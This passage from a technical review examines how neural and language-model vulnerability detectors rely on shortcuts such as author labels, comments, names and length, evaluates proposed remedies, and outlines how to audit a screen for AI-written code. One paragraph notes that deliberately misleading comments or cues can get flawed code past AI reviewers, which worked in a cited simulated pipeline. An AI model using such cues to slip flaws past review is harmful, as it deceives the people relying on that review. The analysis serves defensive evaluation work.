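For Gemini 2.5 Pro, b and c were both 4 and n was 99, so the interval runs from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 5.6. For Llama 3.3, with 12 lost and 11 gained, the loss could be as large as 10 points. These results rule out effects as large as most of those Shahriar and colleagues found, but not a loss of one flaw in twenty.

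The sample is too small to reliably detect a 5-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, although Thornton considers it sufficient. Five lost detections and none gained give p = 0.063, so significance requires at least six losses. If the true loss were 5 points and no verdicts changed the other way, six or more losses would occur only 38% of the time. If verdicts also varied as much as Gemini's did, a study would need about 400 programs for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point loss.

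The results are more informative when combined across the five commercial models, where comments caused 14 losses and 13 gains in 473 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, the average loss would be unlikely to exceed about 2.5 points. The uncertainty is somewhat larger because the models judged the same programs.

The programs were also easy, at least for the commercial models, which found 89% to 96% of the flaws in code without comments. Thornton had confirmed that static analysis tools could detect every flaw. Shahriar and colleagues found that cues had less influence on flaws with recognisable patterns, so the two studies may not conflict. Easy examples cannot fully explain the result, though, because three weaker models found only 53% to 72% of the flaws and were not significantly affected either.

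The scoring may also matter, because Thornton counted a flaw as found only if the answer contained a keyword for that type of vulnerability, whereas Shahriar and colleagues counted any "vulnerable" verdict. A cue that mainly produces unsupported alarms would have less effect on Thornton's score. Thornton did not test safe programs, so the false positive rates are unknown.

### Code that is fluent, commented and labelled as AI-written

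None of these studies tested how the label "AI-written" affects a security verdict. The direction of the effect is hard to predict from the results for human authors, because naming a junior developer made most models flag more code but made GPT-5.2 flag slightly less. A reviewer might find the name of a respected coding model reassuring but treat a general AI label as a warning.

Fluent code and comments could influence a reviewer even without a label. An agent that misunderstood its own code might comment that the input length "is checked above" when it isn't. Liu and Gao's results suggest that a reviewing model might accept such a claim without looking for the check. This is an inference, because their notes came from an analysis tool and Thornton's misleading comments had little effect. The risk is probably greatest for flaws that are hard to recognise in the code itself. People who want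 a flaw to pass review could also use such cues deliberately, and Shahriar and colleagues found that this worked against most of the models they tested in a simulated pipeline.

Contextual bias might also contribute to the lower recall of OpenAI's reviewer on Codex's code, but OpenAI's comparison cannot separate this effect from differences in the code. A better test would give a reviewer the same vulnerable and repaired functions attributed to a human, to an AI and to no one, each with and without an agent's description of the change. It would need to measure both recall and the false positive rate. PrimeVul's 435 test pairs would be barely enough to detect a 5-point loss of recall.

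## Which remedies reduce reliance on shortcuts

A shortcut that a detector learned in training is harder to remove than an author's name in a prompt, which a team can delete. Researchers have tried changing the training examples and how the detector learns from them. A different approach is to ask for evidence that another program can check, such as a crash or a proof, instead of relying on the detector's verdict.

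### Rewriting functions to flip their labels

Training on pairs of functions that differ only in the flaw removes cues such as project and layout. *VISION* describes a way to create such pairs in bulk. The researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini to change PrimeVul functions labelled with improper input validation (CWE-20) as little as possible while reversing each label. In one example, the safe function passes a fixed value to another function, while the rewritten version passes a new parameter, `user_input`, without checking it.

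A graph network trained only on original functions reached 51.8% accuracy. Its accuracy rose to 97.8% when the training data was 60% original functions and 40% rewritten ones.

However, the test set is a tenth of the same collection, and in that collection the label depends almost entirely on who wrote the function:

| Written by | Safe | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Original programmers | 13,349 | 429 |
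| GPT-4o-mini | 429 | 13,349 |

A program that flagged every rewritten function and cleared every original would classify 96.9% of them correctly without checking any for vulnerabilities. Names such as `user_input` could help a network recognise the rewrites.

The 51.8% is also a misleading baseline. The network trained only on originals flagged 3.6% of the vulnerable test functions and essentially none of the safe ones. About 97% of the vulnerable test functions were rewrites, and its training data included no rewrites. Part of the improvement therefore comes from exposure to rewritten code during training.

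The results give mixed evidence on whether the networks relied on authorship. A rule based on authorship reverses the labels in a pair whenever the original is the vulnerable version, which happens in 3.1% of pairs. The network trained on equal shares of originals and rewrites reversed a similar proportion, 3.8%. But the most accurate network reversed none, so it cannot have used authorship alone. The researchers also repeated rare examples in training to balance the classes. If they did this separately for originals and rewrites, authorship would have been a weaker cue, although a network could still have memorised the few hundred repeated functions.

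A test on developers' own repairs would help settle the question, but the paper does not report one. Researchers could also have GPT-4o-mini rewrite every function twice, once reversing the label and once keeping it, and use only the rewrites. Authorship would then no longer predict the label, though edits that add a flaw might still look different from edits that don't.

### Hard negatives and merged datasets

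Training on real repairs avoids the traces that a rewriting model leaves in code. *Data and Context Matter* introduces the VulGate dataset and estimates that about 89% of it consists of hard negatives, which are safe functions that closely resemble vulnerable ones and often differ from them by a single line. VulGate also merges ten earlier datasets, removes duplicates and suspect labels, and adds vulnerabilities up to May 2025. It contains 236,663 functions from 792 projects, and about half of the functions are vulnerable. Merging should weaken cues specific to one project or collection method, and a similar approach helped with TitanVul.

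The best model, UniXcoder-Base-Nine, had an F1 of 88.9% on VulGate's test set and 89.1% on functions from PrimeVul. The paper calls the PrimeVul result a breakthrough because Ding and colleagues had measured only about 21% for similar models on PrimeVul. But vulnerable functions made up 51% of the paper's PrimeVul test and were rare in the one Ding and colleagues used.

That difference accounts for most of the gap. The published precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 14%. In PrimeVul as a whole, about 3% of functions are vulnerable. With that share of vulnerable functions, the same detector would have a precision of 17% and an F1 of 28%, a modest improvement on 21%. The test set's contents are also unclear, because the paper counts 7,422 vulnerable PrimeVul functions in it but only 6,968 in all of PrimeVul.

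The score on VulGate's own test set is surprisingly high for a dataset full of near-identical functions. The fine-tuned models that Huang and colleagues tested on pairs had F1 scores of 59% to 68%. One possible explanation is that merging the ten source datasets introduced a new artefact. The VulGate paper lists one source, VDISC, as containing only vulnerable functions, so if VulGate includes them, a detector could learn to recognise their source. The paper also reports no experiment that removes only the hard negatives, so their contribution is unknown.

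On the samples written by Claude, UniXcoder-Base-Nine found 50% of the vulnerable ones and flagged about 4% of the safe ones, while CodeBERT found only 10% of the vulnerable ones. Both models had trained on VulGate, so that dataset cannot explain the difference. UniXcoder-Base-Nine reads twice as much of each function and had extra pre-training on C and C++, and either could have helped. Training with hard negatives was not enough to make CodeBERT work well on AI-written code.

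### Averaging out names and function calls

Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, tried to cancel the influence of particular features without changing the dataset. In the first step of their method, CausalVul, they look for features that the detector uses but should not. They suspected variable names and the names of the library functions that the code calls.

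They counted which names were most common in the vulnerable training functions and which in the safe ones. Then they edited each test function to resemble the opposite class, either by renaming its variables or by inserting calls that never run. Neither edit changes what the function does. The table shows CodeBERT's F1.

| Change to the test functions | Devign | BigVul |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 36% |
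| Random new variable names | 61% | 32% |
| Variable names from the opposite class | 52% | 21% |
| Random code that never runs | 61% | 35% |
| Unused calls from the opposite class | 52% | 10% |
| Names and calls from the opposite class | 33% | 6% |

Random edits had little effect, which may be why renaming made so little difference in Risse and Böhme's tests. A detector's predictions can still change when someone chooses names to match what it has learned, even if random renaming barely affects them.

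The second stage tries to remove this influence. Let X be the code, Y the label and M the names. Hidden factors, such as who wrote the code, affect both the names and the chance of a flaw. An ordinary detector estimates P(Y | X = x), so it treats the names in x as evidence. CausalVul aims for a different quantity:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, M = m) · P(M = m), summed over all m.

do(X = x) means setting the code to x, regardless of who would normally write such code. The rules of do-calculus show when data collected without intervening are enough to calculate the result of doing so. Here, the formula weights each set of names by how common it is overall, rather than by how often it appears with code like x.

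Suppose two naming styles are equally common, and a detector gives the same code an 80% chance of being vulnerable in the first style and 30% in the second. The adjusted estimate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%, whichever style the programmer used.

In practice, CausalVul approximates the formula in four steps:

1. A fine-tuned model such as CodeBERT converts each function x into a list of numbers, r.
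2. For each training function, the software selects or constructs another function that has the same label and shares many of its telltale names. The first four of the model's twelve layers convert this second function into another list, M.
3. A small classifier learns to predict the label from r and M together. The aim is for it to take its information about names from M.
4. To judge a new function, the classifier combines its r with the M of 40 random training functions and averages the 40 predictions.

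The method's weak point is r, which the model calculates from the whole function, including the names. Averaging over M cannot remove what r already contains. The method assumes that r captures the real causes of a flaw, but Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they are not sure it does.

UniXcoder, trained on BigVul and tested on Devign, gained the most on unseen projects. Its F1 rose from 7% to 21%, but flagging every function in Devign would score about 65%. When models were trained on Devign and tested on BigVul, the best F1 was 13%, up from 11%, which is roughly the score from flagging every function in BigVul. These are the best results from six versions of the method, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. The paper does not report AUCs, which might show that the models have some ability to rank functions.

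CausalVul also did little to protect detectors from the edits that had exposed the problem. When the edits used both names and calls from the opposite class, CausalVul raised F1 on BigVul from 5–7% to 7–10%. Its first stage, which finds the shortcuts, is more convincing than its second.

### Averaging out length

*Mitigating fix reversal* applies a similar idea to length, which misleads detectors on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions because repairs usually add code. In one test, the researchers padded a vulnerable function with comments until it was as long as its repaired version. CodeBERT's vulnerability estimate rose above the alarm threshold, although the comments did not change the flaw.

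Their method, CFVul, gives the classifier the function's length L as a separate input alongside its content c. During training, both versions of a function receive the same length, and the training procedure pushes the score of the vulnerable one above that of its repair. To judge a new function, CFVul ignores the actual length and averages the scores s for K fixed lengths:

score(c) = [s(c, L₁) + s(c, L₂) + … + s(c, L_K)] / K.

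CFVul also reads the whole function in overlapping windows. CodeBERT reads only the first 510 tokens, so it cannot respond to repairs that lie entirely beyond that point, as 79% do in PrimeVul's vulnerable functions of over 4,000 tokens.

CFVul scored the vulnerable version higher than the repaired one in 59.4% of PrimeVul's test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When the repair had lengthened the function by more than 15%, CFVul did so in 48.4% of pairs, up from 25.8% for CodeBERT. The method therefore removed most of a strong bias toward scoring the repaired version higher, but it still did no better than chance on these pairs. Some of the bias may also remain, because the representation of the content can reflect the amount of code.

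### Crashes, tests and expert checks

VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's security researchers focused on memory corruption when they used Claude to look for flaws, because crash monitors and address sanitisers leave little doubt about whether such a flaw is real. An address sanitiser adds checks that stop a program when it accesses memory illegally.

However, many flaws never cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about programs that break implicit rules for how they should behave, a kind of flaw that automated tools rarely detect. The payment function in Liu and Böhme's study is an example. It runs normally even when one person cancels another's payment. To detect this flaw by running the code, someone first has to turn the rule into a test that tries to cancel another person's payment and fails if the attempt succeeds. The test should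 fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the repaired one.

Where no such test exists, experts can check the reported flaws. Anthropic's update on Project Glasswing covers 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Outside security firms assessed most of them, and Anthropic assessed the rest. Of these, 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating. Expert review measures precision much better than developers' reactions do, but neither accounts for missed flaws.

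### Proofs

A proof can cover every input up to a limit, not only the inputs that someone tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software with large numbers of generated inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

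The proofs cover 239 entry points, small test programs that pass input to a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that each program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

A separate program, the proof checker, verifies every step of the proof, and the code's length, style and author don't affect the result. If a shortcut led the model to a faulty proof, the checker would reject it, and the team would have no proof rather than a false assurance.

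The guarantee covers only the stated property and conditions. A payment system proven never to crash could still let people cancel each other's payments. The proofs also do not cover larger inputs or library functions that the entry points never call, and they assume a model of Linux on RISC-V processors. Most software runs on other processors, particularly x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents an end-to-end proof for a Linux program on x86, which is harder to model. That proof also covers the compiled program, so it does not assume a bug-free compiler.

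Choosing what to prove is now the harder part of formal verification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 translated a software development kit into formal language and produced 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. They consider the bugs real and the method excellent for finding them, but the exercise did not prove the rest of the code correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that software described this way can still have bugs.

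If the same AI agent writes the code and the specification, a proof can succeed even though the code is vulnerable. An agent that forgot to check who owns a payment may also forget to require that check in the specification. A person or a separate system should therefore choose the property to be proved.

### Evaluating a screen for AI-written code

Most code changes will come with neither a crash nor a complete proof, so a team still needs to know how far it can trust its screening classifier. The evaluation below combines five tests.

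| Test | Failure it would expose |
|---|---|
| Natural flaws in agents' code, each with its repaired version | the screen reacts to features that both versions share, or finds only flaws that someone inserted |
| Code from coding models and projects that the screen has not trained on | the screen has learned one model's style or one project's habits |
| Simple rules based only on length, layout, word counts or the number of checks | a detector can pass the test without recognising flaws |
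| Precision at the real flaw rate | most alarms are false despite a high F1 |
| An expert audit of a random sample of accepted code | the screen misses flaws that nobody reports |

For the first test, the team can collect past repairs to code that an agent wrote. Where possible, it should confirm each label with a test that fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the repaired one. About 400 pairs would be enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, how often the screen classifies both versions correctly. The team should also report how many pairs the screen reverses by flagging only the repaired version.

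The second test needs four groups of code, covering familiar and new coding models in both familiar and new projects. If the screen does worse only when the coding model is new, it has probably learned something about the familiar models' style. If it does worse only when the project is new, the problem comes from the change of project. Giving several coding models the same tasks would keep differences between tasks from distorting the comparison.

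Teams should test the simple rules on the same examples as the screen. On PrimeVul, *Mitigating fix reversal* found that ranking functions by length alone gave an AUC comparable to a fine-tuned CodeBERT's. Always picking the shorter version as vulnerable is right for 81% of PrimeVul's training pairs, which would beat CFVul by a wide margin. A team that uses rewritten code, as VISION did, should also train a classifier to recognise the rewrites and check how well that classifier predicts the labels.

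To calculate precision at the real flaw rate, the team needs a false positive rate measured on ordinary changes. Repaired functions are unusually hard to clear, so a rate measured only on them would make the screen look worse than it is in daily use. The team also has to estimate the flaw rate partly from the audit, because the known flaws are only those someone has noticed.

The audit also provides an estimate of recall. If experts find k flawed changes in a random sample of n, and the screen accepted A changes in total, then

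missed flaws ≈ A × k / n,

and adding the number of flaws caught gives the total needed to calculate recall.

The audit sample has to be large because missed flaws are rare. Suppose the screen receives 10,000 changes, 100 of them flawed, and has a false positive rate of 5%. If it catches 20 of the flaws, an audit of 300 accepted changes has a 92% chance of finding at least one that it missed. If it catches 80, the chance is 48%, and the team would have to audit about 1,300 changes to raise it to 95%. A small audit can reveal a very poor screen, but an audit that finds no flaws does not show that the screen is good.

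The team can make the audit more efficient by sampling more heavily where it expects misses, such as changes from a new coding model or changes that passed only after several rewrites. It must then weight the results by each kind of change's actual share of all changes. The auditors should be able to run the code and read the whole repository, and they should not rely on the model used for screening, which may miss the same flaws.
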